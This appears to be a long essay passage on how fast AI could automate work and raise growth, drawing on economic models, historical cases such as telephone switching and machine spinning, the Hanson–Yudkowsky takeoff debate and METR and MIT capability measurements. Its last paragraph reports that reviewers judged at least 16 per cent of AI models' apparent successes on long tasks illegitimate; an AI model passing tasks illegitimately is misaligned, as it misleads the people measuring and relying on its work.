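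Nobody can earn more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. If $15,000 of compute a year can do an accountant's work, no firm will pay an accountant $16,000. The same limit applies to supplementary work, so wages there stay flat too. Labour's share of income approaches zero, and nearly all income goes to the owners of compute.

Even so, Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as before AGI. They could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce, so in a competitive market their labour must be worth at least that much. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, also show that automation can raise wages while lowering the labour share. Restrepo acknowledges that his argument fails if the AI economy competes with people for land or energy, although he expects AI to help expand the supply of both. His result also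 covers only workers' total earnings, so some people's wages could fall a long way while the total rose.

The labour share might take a long time to collapse. Restrepo puts the world's computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain's at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. On the lowest estimate for a brain, eight billion brains have 8,000 times the capacity of all the world's computers, and compute would have to double 13 times to match them. On the highest, it would have to double 23 times. But AI might need far less compute than a brain to do the same job, and the collapse would then come sooner.

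The change could be gradual or sudden, depending on whether compute or automation methods are scarce. If AI can already do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually as more chips become available, and total wages rise as they do. If compute is plentiful but nobody yet knows how to automate a task, firms automate it as soon as someone finds a method. People whose skills AI can't yet replace may earn unusually high wages until AI learns the last of their tasks, when their pay drops suddenly. A jump in AI capability while compute is plentiful would produce this sudden kind of change.

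Restrepo doesn't expect growth to explode. In his model, output grows as fast as compute, or somewhat faster if AI also does science. But he takes the growth of compute as given. If chip purchases sped up as the economy grew richer, compute would grow faster too, and growth could become superexponential.

In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) define explosive growth as more than 30 per cent a year and review three arguments for it and nine against. One argument in favour is that output can fund more research as well as more machines. Doubling the number of machines while improving the technology could then more than double output, which would fund still faster growth.

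Another argument does not require technology to improve. Part of each year's output is saved and spent on AI workers and other capital. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that output would grow by more than 30 per cent a year if an AI worker as productive as an average American cost less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output saved. They estimate the cost at $15,000, assuming the software is as efficient as a human brain. At that cost, a saving rate of 20 per cent would be enough, and many Western countries have saved that much. The third argument is that output could rise very quickly for a short time if machines took over many tasks at once.

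Erdil and Besiroglu think widespread automation followed by explosive growth is about as likely as not by the end of this century. They think regulation could prevent it, but probably only if governments around the world kept cooperating. Shortages of land, energy and other inputs might also limit growth, although Erdil and Besiroglu find that people who raise this objection rarely calculate by how much. Their own calculations assume AI that can broadly replace workers, so they disagree with Jones and Tonetti mainly about when such AI will exist.

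### Whether the weak links could go sooner

In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham argues that if people are still a bottleneck, AGI hasn't arrived, because AGI could do every task as well as they can. He reads forecasts of modest growth as predictions that AGI is decades away, and asks why economists are so confident of that. Jones and Tonetti's reason is that machines have taken over human tasks at a fairly steady rate since 1950. The main dispute is whether that rate will continue.

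Cunningham calculates what would follow if it didn't. He assumes 100 million AI workers in 2030, roughly the number of advanced AI chips he expects by then, and doubles them every year. Once they far outnumber people, the workforce doubles every year as well. In a standard model in which labour receives two thirds of income, doubling the workforce raises output by a factor of 2^(2/3), or about 59 per cent, before firms add any capital. (His draft gives the increase as a third, which is too low.)

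Slow adoption would delay this less than one might expect. Suppose the economy closes only 3.5 per cent of the gap between actual and possible output each year, which would halve a fixed gap in 20 years. If possible output doubles every year, actual output still nearly triples in five years. But the economy would then have to add more than its entire original output in the fifth year alone, and firms that take 20 years to adopt an ordinary technology might not be able to build factories and retrain staff that fast.

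Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040. He accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but thinks that AI broke the historical trend about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. Jones and Tonetti list several jobs that people seem likely to keep doing for decades, such as calming an elderly patient with dementia, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at any of those jobs that growth requires.

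His evidence is strongest for cognitive work, where AI can complete longer and longer tasks. He assumes the same pattern will hold for physical work, and believes the remaining work is mostly ordinary engineering of robot hardware. Even if he is right, factories would still have to make the robots, and robot output has recently doubled only about every three years. Jones also points out that self-driving cars are still spreading more than 20 years after they first did well in a public competition, in 2005.

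The model also has a fixed list of tasks, as Bayesian Investor points out. In reality, a new way of producing something might avoid a human task altogether. Jones and Tonetti partly answer this by defining tasks broadly, so that a farmer who tills the soil by hand, with an ox or with a satellite-guided tractor is doing the same task. A factory that made houses with the wiring already installed would count as automating the task of wiring. Jones and Tonetti therefore allow for such inventions, but assume they will arrive at roughly the historical rate.

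Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several changes to Jones and Tonetti's model. In their simulations, research improves machines across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Coey expects companies to direct research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are. Companies have always had this incentive, so the historical figures already include some of its effect. But the incentive would grow as the remaining human tasks became more expensive, and AI could help researchers act on it.

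Coey also notes that the model has only one stock of ideas, so AI research can't speed up separately from other research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* has a separate stock for each field and allows progress in one to help the others. Automation can then offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas*, this model allows explosive growth even with bottlenecks, as long as automation advances fast enough. But AI research also has weak links, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) finds that progress slows if the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks too slowly.

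Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers grow with investment. This would make a large difference only if they could do the tasks that now hold production back, since even many more programmers would not help much with a shortage of electricians.

His point about people and machines working together may matter more. Jones and Tonetti assume that people improve at their own tasks by only 0.5 per cent a year, a figure they chose by judgement. If AI advice made nurses and electricians 5 per cent better each year, the tasks people still did would hold back growth much less.

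Finally, a country or company trying to outgrow the rest of the world wouldn't need to automate everything. Jones and Tonetti study the whole American economy, including its schools and hospitals. To expand its industry, an operator would mainly need mines, power stations, chip factories and robots. If machines could run all of those, it could keep growing even if schools and hospitals still depended on people. But that smaller system has weak links too. For example, a shortage of people who could repair chip-making machines would be enough to hold it back.

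## How fast earlier technologies improved and spread

Jones and Tonetti's slower forecast assumes that machines will keep taking over human work at roughly the pace of the past 70 years. Earlier technologies give some idea of how often such a pace changes suddenly, because they show how often a technology abruptly gets much better and how long people take to adopt the improved version.

### How often technologies jump

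The research group AI Impacts (2019) searched history for sudden jumps. It gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking the public, and measured 38 trends, such as the height of the tallest building and the time needed to cross the Atlantic. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years early the record had come. For example, if the record height for buildings had been rising by half a metre a year, a building that beat the record by 60 metres would be about 120 years early. They called a jump large if it equalled at least a century of progress, and robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend.

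*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) lists ten events that caused large, robust jumps in technological progress. The atomic bomb was the most dramatic. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. The first intercontinental missiles cut the time needed to send a weapon from Moscow to New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

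About a third of the trends had at least one such jump, and these jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the average trend's progress. Technology in general probably progresses more smoothly. AI Impacts (2015) treats the frequency as a loose upper bound because it chose trends that it thought might contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate count, finds big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. Its author supposes that a third of those would meet the stricter standard, which would lower the share to 8 per cent.

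The size of a jump also depends on how the researchers extend the trend. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which made it roughly 400 years early by the usual method. But warships had been growing faster and faster, and Grace calculates that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early on a curve that allows for this. Someone who expects AI progress to accelerate should likewise be surprised less often than someone who expects it to continue at a steady rate.

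Some jumps came from steady progress that crossed a threshold. In 1903 the Wright brothers' plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liner of 1909, but it couldn't fly far. Planes gained speed and range for the next 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic. In 1919 a plane flew the roughly 1,600 miles nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI could similarly have a sudden effect if it improved smoothly until it was reliable enough to work without supervision. But anyone following the range of planes could have anticipated the 1919 record, so a jump of this kind need not surprise rivals or governments.

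Few of the ten events gave anyone much economic power. The *Great Eastern* never filled its holds and lost money for years. The first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been quicker for a message of more than 1,400 words. Germany's Paris Gun fired shells 25 times as high as any earlier weapon but could hit only city-sized targets. Across Grace's data, trends in product features, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, counting the less certain ones, while trends in all other measures had 0.7. A single feature can improve suddenly more easily than a technology's overall value can, and economic control would depend on the overall value.

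The strongest evidence for a sudden shift is that a jump often marks the start of a faster trend. Grace finds a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. In 1986 physicists found a new kind of superconductor, a material that carries electricity without resistance when cold enough. The record temperature for superconductivity rose from about 30 degrees above absolute zero to about 125 by 1988. Grace calls the link between jumps and faster progress a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a rival still catching up with the first jump may face several more.

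### Whether one team could find the big improvement

Robin Hanson, who invented the UberTool story, expects rapid change once AI can replace most workers, but he expects it to happen across the world, not in one place. He argues in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that most of the value of innovation comes from many small improvements. One team could leap far ahead only if AI were unusually "lumpy", with much of its progress arriving in a few large pieces. *How Different AGI Software*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, adds that most innovation comes from detailed practice and little from abstract theory. A team working in secret would miss most of what others learned by using the technology.

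Hanson proposes using citations to test whether progress in machine learning is much more concentrated in a few large advances than progress in other fields. In most academic disciplines, citations follow the same distribution once each paper's count is divided by the average for its field and year. If machine learning's progress is that concentrated, a few papers should receive an unusually large share of its citations. Hanson doesn't expect to find this, but he concedes that citations might reflect only how an advance ranks within its field. The distribution would then look the same whether the best advance was slightly or vastly better than the rest.

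The test also misses improvements that are worth little until they are combined. A reader commenting on Hanson's post gives the first atomic bomb as an example. Engineers made many advances that had no effect on the yield of any weapon, and then the yield went from nothing to 22 kilotons. Hanson accepts nuclear weapons as an exception to his general pattern, and the dispute is about whether AI will be another.

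Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, describes what he saw as a large, sudden advance in AI. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, became superhuman in three days. It learned only by playing against itself and used none of the knowledge people had built up over centuries of studying the game. Yudkowsky argues that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory should have needed specialised components and knowledge from many other companies, but DeepMind had instead simplified its design. In two years, Go programs had gone from being unable to challenge a professional to being far better than any human, without needing to redesign themselves.

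Hanson replied that one large advance should barely change our estimate of how often large advances happen, just as one big earthquake shouldn't change our estimate of how often big earthquakes happen. Two in a row would be stronger evidence. Yudkowsky asked what would change Hanson's mind "short of the world actually ending". That is a reasonable complaint about any theory that can explain away each exception.

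Go is a favourable case for a single team, because a program can play millions of games and the result of each is unambiguous. DeepMind's lead was also short. In May 2018 Facebook released ELF OpenGo, which was based on DeepMind's published methods and beat top professionals. AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that ability can jump, but it gives little reason to think the team responsible can stay ahead, at least if it publishes its methods. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which later compared the side predictions both men made in their debate, concludes that Hanson probably did a little better.

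Yudkowsky also warns that progress may look smooth only afterwards, when people know what to measure. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates this with an AI whose IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, reaching 73 after six years and 219 after seven. An employer would see a system that was useless one year and better than any employee the next. This could make automation abrupt, but a rival one year behind would reach 219 a year later.

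Small innovations could still end up inside one very large firm. In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson agrees with the engineer Eric Drexler that advanced AI is likely to consist of many narrow services, often from separate companies. Hanson argues that firms usually do for themselves only the work that needs close coordination or is hard to set out in a contract, and do better to buy the rest from specialists. The AI researcher Rohin Shah instead expects a single system to perform best at most tasks, because systems that learn a whole task at once have tended to beat systems assembled from separate parts.

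Shah and Hanson have each been partly right so far. The leading AI companies sell general models that can do many kinds of work, which is closer to what Shah expected. But several companies sell models of similar ability, and none has the lead that Hanson thought unlikely.

### Why adoption has taken decades

A better machine may take a long time to replace a worse one. Eli Whitney's famous cotton gin of 1793 removed seeds from cotton, but Grace finds that people kept using other methods for at least another sixty years.

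Factories took decades to switch to electricity, mainly because they had to be rebuilt. Thomas Edison opened his first power stations in 1882. The economic historian Paul David estimated in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) that electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and about half some twenty years later. In an older factory, one large steam engine drove every machine through long shafts and belts. An owner who replaced the engine with one large electric motor gained little. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. But that could require a new building, and few owners would scrap a building they could still use.

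Tractors spread slowly on American farms. According to the agricultural census, about 4 per cent of farms had one in 1920 and 23 per cent in 1940. In *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* (2014), the economists Rodolfo Manuelli and Ananth Seshadri argue that farmers saw the benefits but had reasons to wait. Tractors kept getting better, and the extra labour that horses needed was expensive only after farm wages rose. By the same reasoning, a firm might put off replacing its staff with AI if wages were falling or if it expected next year's system to be much better.

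The power loom needed decades of improvement after Edmund Cartwright patented one in 1785. Early models often broke the thread, and workers had to keep stopping them to treat the yarn with paste. Hand-loom weavers also accepted lower and lower pay, which let them compete with the machines for longer. Edward Baines's history of the cotton industry (1835) puts the number of power looms in Britain at about 2,400 in 1813 and 100,000 in 1833.

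Technologies have also been slow to move between countries. Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn, in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over nearly two centuries. On average, a country first adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, and widespread use came later still. Newer technologies have spread faster than older ones, so the average may be a poor guide to AI. Faster spread supports the claim of a sudden shift in control by speeding up automation, but weakens it by helping rivals catch up.

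Comin and Mestieri later found that the lag between rich and poor countries in adopting new technologies has shrunk, while the gap in how intensively they use them has widened. A country could therefore have access to the same AI as the leading country and still fall further behind in output.

### The telephone exchange

Early telephone calls depended on operators, nearly all of them young women, who connected callers by plugging wires into a switchboard. The number of possible connections grew much faster than the number of customers. An exchange with 1,000 customers has about 500,000 possible pairs of callers, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. By the early 1920s AT&T, the main American telephone company, was the country's largest employer, and about half of its workers were operators.

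Machines could have done this work much earlier. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date the invention of mechanical switching, which let customers dial their own calls, to March 1889. AT&T installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919, and replaced its last local switchboard, on Santa Catalina Island in California, in June 1978. The change took nearly 60 years from the first installation and about 90 from the invention.

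The change from manual switchboards to dial telephones was abrupt in any one place. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, describe how workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new equipment in a few minutes. Cities of up to 100,000 people usually changed over all at once. The telephone company had to spend two to three years beforehand getting approval from regulators, setting up the equipment, giving every customer a new telephone and printing directories with new numbers. Nationally, the change was slow, with dials on 32 per cent of AT&T's telephones by 1930 and 60 per cent by 1940.

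The timing also depended on local managers. Lawrence and Lowell are similar industrial towns ten miles apart in Massachusetts, but Lawrence changed over in December 1924 and Lowell in March 1939.

AT&T delayed automation partly because the technology was immature. When it began testing mechanical equipment in 1902, it found that the equipment compared poorly with operators on cost and performance. But Feigenbaum and Gross put more weight on how much of the business was built around operators. AT&T couldn't automate the operators' work without also changing its prices, billing, accounting, equipment and customer service. They contrast this with a washing machine, which replaces washing by hand without changing the rest of the household's work.

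Market size explains much of the remaining delay. The machines were most useful in large cities, where the number of possible connections had become unmanageable. In a small town, a few operators could handle every call, and the machines did not save enough to justify buying them until they improved or the town grew. The Depression and wartime copper shortages also slowed the work, but not for long enough to explain the decades it took.

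AT&T took nearly 60 years to automate, even though it had money, skilled managers and a dominant share of the market, and made its own equipment. The way regulators set its prices gave it a further reason to invest in machinery. Its slow progress shows that owning a technology and controlling the market for it do not guarantee fast automation. A handful of independent telephone companies adopted mechanical switching while AT&T still relied on operators, but having the technology early did not guarantee them control of the market. AT&T's share of American telephones rose from about half in the early 1900s to 79 per cent by the early 1930s, as it bought up independent companies.

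### What happened to the operators

When a city switched to dialling, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent almost immediately. To find out what happened to existing operators, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees to follow about 27,000 of them from one census to the next. They compared these women with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, and with operators in cities that had not yet switched.

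Operators over 25 did worst, and were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working ten years later. Among former operators of all ages who still had jobs, automation raised the chance of having moved to a lower-paying occupation by about 10 percentage points. Few found other work in the telephone industry. A government survey of 78 displaced operators found that 51 had jobs a year later, but many of them had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

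Women who entered the labour market after the change did much better, and their overall employment rate did not fall. More of them took typing and secretarial jobs, which paid about as well, or restaurant jobs, which paid less. The youngest were the most likely to work in restaurants. Feigenbaum and Gross found no clear fall in young women's wages, although their data can't rule out a change of 10 per cent in either direction.

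The new secretarial jobs were mostly in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross take this as evidence that employers found new uses for newly available workers. The recovery was weaker during the Depression and in manufacturing cities, which had fewer openings for young women.

Two features of the telephone case made adjustment easier. As many as 40 per cent of operators left each year anyway, so the company could shrink its workforce partly by hiring fewer people. The switching machines could only connect calls, not type letters or serve meals, so they didn't replace workers in the jobs that absorbed the next generation. Even nearly complete automation of telephone operating removed only about 2 per cent of young women's jobs in a typical city. An AI system that could do an operator's work might also do a typist's, and a firm could deploy it in both jobs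 in the same year. The telephone case is therefore good evidence about automation of one occupation, but much weaker evidence about automation of most cognitive work at once.

### When automation was fast

Some technologies have spread quickly because people could use them without changing much else. Feigenbaum and Gross cite hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant much like ordinary seed, and vaccines and antibiotics, which doctors could use without reorganising medicine.

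The collapse of hand spinning shows that machines can also destroy a very large occupation within a generation or so. In the mid-eighteenth century, spinning was the most common paid work for women in England, and many did it at home. James Hargreaves invented the spinning jenny in the 1760s, Richard Arkwright patented the water frame in 1769, and Samuel Crompton followed with the spinning mule in 1779. By about 1800, machines did most of the cotton spinning in Britain. Wool and flax took longer because inventors had to adapt the machines to different fibres.

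Machine spinning spread quickly mainly because it saved so much labour. According to the estimates in the historian Stanley Chapman's *The Cotton Industry in the Industrial Revolution* (1972), Indian hand spinners needed more than 50,000 hours to spin 100 pounds of cotton. Crompton's mule cut this to about 2,000 hours in 1780, and mules with powered assistance cut it to about 300 by 1795. No hand spinner could accept a wage low enough to compete. Weavers could also use machine-made yarn on their existing looms, so nobody had to reorganise weaving first.

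Weaving then became the bottleneck. Cheap yarn raised demand for hand-loom weavers, whose earnings and numbers rose until good power looms ruined them. The whole process took about 70 years, although each half felt sudden to the people who lost their work. Restrepo's model predicts the same rise and fall for the last workers whose skills AI can't yet replace.

Hundreds of British mills adopted mechanised spinning and competed with each other, especially after Arkwright lost his patents in 1785, so no single firm gained control of the economy. Britain gained a long lead over other countries and tried to protect it by banning exports of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Samuel Slater, who had worked in an English mill, left for the United States anyway in 1789 and helped build a spinning mill in Rhode Island from memory the following year. A government could guard the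 parameters of an AI model more closely than knowledge in a worker's head, but people who know how to train such models can still change employers.

### American jobs from 1999 to 2019

By the 2010s many people expected AI to produce a new wave of automation. In a Democratic presidential debate in October 2019, the moderator cited a study's estimate that about a quarter of American jobs could disappear within ten years. Scholl and Hanson (2019), in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*, looked for early signs of such a wave in 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of American job were between 1999 and 2019.

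The study found no significant change in the average level of automation, and the same features of a job predicted automation throughout the period. Hanson writes in *Automation*, his summary on Overcoming Bias, that the best predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work. That describes traditional machinery better than AI. Jobs that became more automated did not go on to lose pay or employment.

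Automation may have increased in ways the reports don't show. An expert who called an office job "highly automated" in 1999 might have been thinking of a word processor and a fax machine, which would have seemed ordinary by 2019. Hanson acknowledges that automation could have risen greatly if standards drifted in this way. Jobs had also become better suited to automation, by enough to predict a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation.

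Jones and Tonetti's estimates suggest that standards drifted. If machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, after two decades they would be doing 29 per cent of the tasks humans did at the start, which is hard to reconcile with no change. But Jones and Tonetti got their estimates by asking ChatGPT, so neither measure is reliable enough to correct the other.

The study is better evidence that the pattern of automation had not changed, because a general drift in standards would not make the experts favour different kinds of job. It also shows that forecasts from the early 2010s predicted faster automation than occurred. It can't show much about today's AI, since its data stop three years before ChatGPT was released.

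### Whether AI will spread differently

In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the older pattern and take decades to have large economic effects. They don't claim that these effects will be easy to predict, and they count cars and social media among the technologies whose effects on society surprised everyone.

A new technology goes through separate stages: inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people to change how they work. Jotwell, a journal of reviews of legal scholarship, gives an example from law. One company trains a better language model, another uses it to build a legal research tool, and law firms then decide whether to use the tool throughout their practice. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* divides the last stage in two. Individual lawyers might start using the tool within weeks,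 but changes to how firms organise work, and to the rules on who is responsible for mistakes, come later. Each stage is limited by different things, so a much better model need not speed up the last one.

AI avoids some of the old delays. AT&T had to install machinery in every exchange and deliver a dial telephone to every home, whereas a new AI model for office work reaches customers over the internet, on computers they already own. AI still needs data centres, which take time to build, and robots for physical work. AT&T also had to get regulatory approval and change its billing, prices and customer service, and delivering software over the internet doesn't speed up changes like these. Quick access explains why many people have tried AI, but it doesn't mean that employers have rebuilt their work around it.

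Narayanan, in slides published by the World Bank, compares AI to factory electrification and argues that slow adoption also limits invention. AI developers have already used the text on the internet, he says, so future systems will have to learn by doing, which they can do only where people let them work. Self-driving cars took decades partly for this reason. If he is right, a company that kept its best system to itself would give up some of the experience it needed to improve it. Use also improves the technology in Sytsma's flywheel, but there it helps the leader, who has the most users.

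Second Thoughts contrasts this with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence inside its own laboratory. AlphaGo Zero shows that some abilities can improve greatly without outside experience. Much of AI research may be like Go in this respect, while driving, nursing and selling may be less so. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore stronger against sudden automation of the whole economy than against a sudden jump in AI's ability to do research.

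Another reply is that past delays are a poor guide because AI can do some of the work of adoption. The writer Derek Thompson (2026) observes that cars changed the world but did not transform themselves. Similarly, a tractor couldn't redesign the farm around itself. An AI system might be able to rewrite a company's billing software, draw up new procedures and train the staff, which is much of what AT&T spent decades working out. AI could also reduce the disadvantage of small markets. A town with few telephones could not justify the cost of a mechanical exchange, but if AI mostly adapted itself to each customer, a small firm might be able to afford it almost as early as a large one.

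How much time this would save depends on the steps AI can't speed up. Suppose a hospital needs 18 months to rebuild its software and procedures and another six to get approval from regulators. If AI makes the rebuilding ten times as fast, the total falls from 24 months to just under eight. Making the rebuilding a hundred times as fast would save less than two months more. These figures are invented, but approvals, contracts and votes are real obstacles, and they exist partly because people want a chance to object. Governments can shorten these steps, as they do in emergencies, and a government that feared falling behind a rival might do so for AI.

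In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes it continuous with earlier technologies. The objection is logically sound, but it shows only that AI could break the pattern. In the early 1780s, the slow spread of the steam engine, in use since early in the century, would not have shown anyone how quickly hand spinning was about to vanish. To expect a similar break, we would need a reason to think AI resembles the spinning mule more than the telephone exchange. The two best possible reasons are an enormous cost advantage and an ability to fit into existing work without much rebuilding. A system that could take over a remote employee's whole job, using the same email and software, might have both.

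An operator could also compete with other firms instead of waiting for them to change. New factories could use electric motors properly from the start because they had no old building to protect. Similarly, a company with a very capable AI might set up its own accountancy or software business, designed to run with few people, and take customers from firms that were slow to change. This is close to Hanson's UberTool plan. It would work best where customers can switch suppliers easily and the law doesn't require a licensed person to do the work. In medicine, banking or electricity supply, the new business would need the same permissions as its established rivals, who would have good reason to oppose its applications.

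## Tests of whether AI ability rises smoothly or in jumps

Researchers can look for jumps in AI ability directly by giving older and newer models the same kinds of work and comparing the results. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) ran what is probably the broadest such test on ordinary job tasks. Their paper, *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, reports rapid progress across many tasks and little sign of sudden leaps. Tests of software work and puzzles show much steeper gains. The difference is partly real and partly a result of how the tests measure ability.

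### Crashing waves and rising tides

Suppose we plot a model's success rate on tasks against how long those tasks take a person. If the curve is steep, the model nearly always succeeds at tasks below a certain length and nearly always fails at longer ones. As models improve, the steep part moves toward longer tasks, and the tasks it passes over quickly go from almost certain failure to almost certain success. Mertens and colleagues call this a crashing wave. In a rising tide, the curve is nearly flat, and each improvement raises success on short and long tasks by about the same amount.

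The two patterns differ in which tasks improve together, not in how fast they improve. A flat curve could in principle rise by 40 points in a month, and ability would then jump on almost every task at once.

The tasks in the study come from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what people do in each occupation. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to pick out the tasks, about 63 per cent of the total, on which a language model could save at least a tenth of the worker's time. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of these tasks that included all the necessary information. The researchers tested 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025, with five models answering each example. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation rated the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that AI had written them. A 7 meant that the answer was just good enough for a manager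 to accept without changes, an 8 meant that it matched an average worker's, and a 9 meant that it was better.

In April 2026, Mertens and colleagues released preliminary results covering over 3,000 tasks. The July version covers 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings. Across all models, 60 per cent of answers scored at least 7, about 50 per cent scored at least 8, and 27 per cent scored 9.

Success fell only slowly as tasks got longer. The fitted curve is

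log(p / (1 − p)) = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(T),

where p is the chance of scoring at least 7 and T is the number of minutes the task takes a person. It gives 68 per cent for a ten-minute task, 62 per cent for 100 minutes and 55 per cent for 1,000 minutes, or nearly 17 hours. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data on software and research tasks, the slope was −1.08, four times as steep. If a model succeeds half the time at one length, it succeeds at tasks ten times as long about 25 per cent of the time on METR's slope and 43 per cent on MIT's.

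Newer models did better than older ones by about the same amount at every task length, but larger models had their biggest advantage over smaller ones on short tasks.

Between spring 2024 and summer 2025, the best models went from about 60 per cent success to over 70 per cent on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Across task lengths, success rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year. In the same data, the length of task that models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, a 22-fold increase in a year. Both figures are correct. Success falls only slowly as tasks get longer, so a small rise in success greatly increases the length of task that models can do 60 per cent of the time. Mertens and colleagues prefer the success rates for this reason.

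Mertens and colleagues project that, if the trend continues, models will succeed on most of these tasks 88 to 97 per cent of the time by 2030 at the lowest acceptable quality, and 78 to 91 per cent of the time at better than average quality. The projection multiplies the odds of success by a constant factor each year, so it can't contain a jump. They call it an upper bound because growth in compute may slow down. But it would be too low if AI progress sped up, as people who expect a sudden shift in control predict.

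### What the MIT study can't show

The study excluded physical work and tasks that require a model to open files, use software or talk to people over several days. Each example was about 150 words long, and models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. A task that takes a person a week may lose much of its difficulty when GPT-5 condenses it to a paragraph.

The required success rate was also low, at 60 per cent. At 80 per cent, even the best models never managed tasks longer than about five minutes during the period studied. The study doesn't measure adoption, and in an interview with Murray in *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens warned against reading its success rates as the share of tasks that firms could or should automate today.

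The blog post *Rising Tides*, written with help from several chatbots in response to the earlier version, raises further objections. A legal brief that is barely good enough still needs a lawyer to check it, which uses up much of the time saved. Raters may also have grown tired or generous when they judged long tasks, which would flatten the curve. The study recruited them through Prolific, a platform that many AI developers use, so they may have guessed that they were grading AI. Some estimates of task length also look wrong, such as a week for planning a leadership programme.

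The last objection, about errors in the time estimates, probably can't explain the result. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the typical estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 for such errors to turn METR's slope into theirs. Generous marking of long tasks is harder to rule out, because the study has no independent check on whether the answers would have worked.

The newest models in the study date from August 2025. The best model at that time, GPT-5, scores 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 162.5. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether progress on office work has since sped up or slowed down.

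### Longer and longer software tasks

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which an AI system succeeds half the time. METR measures length by timing skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks. A two-hour horizon therefore refers to how long the tasks take people, and AI usually finishes them much faster.

GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of about four minutes. GPT-5 reached 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted that the record would rise from about five hours to around 24 by the end of the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February, two and a half months after the previous record-holder came out.

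If horizons had been doubling every four months, they would have grown by about 0.6 of a doubling in 2.5 months. The estimates rose by 1.3 doublings. That looks like a small jump, but the 95 per cent range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the new model might have been hardly better than the old one. METR had too few long tasks to measure it well. By May, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

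*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the measurements in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This growth is very fast, but its rate is close to the earlier one.

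METR also added tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. AI could therefore improve suddenly at coding without a similar jump in management or research judgement.

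The horizon is also much shorter when more reliability is required. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* quotes a METR report from May that put the best public models' horizon at about 12 hours for 50 per cent success and 1.5 hours for 80 per cent. On tasks longer than eight hours, reviewers judged at least 16 per cent of the apparent successes illegitimate.

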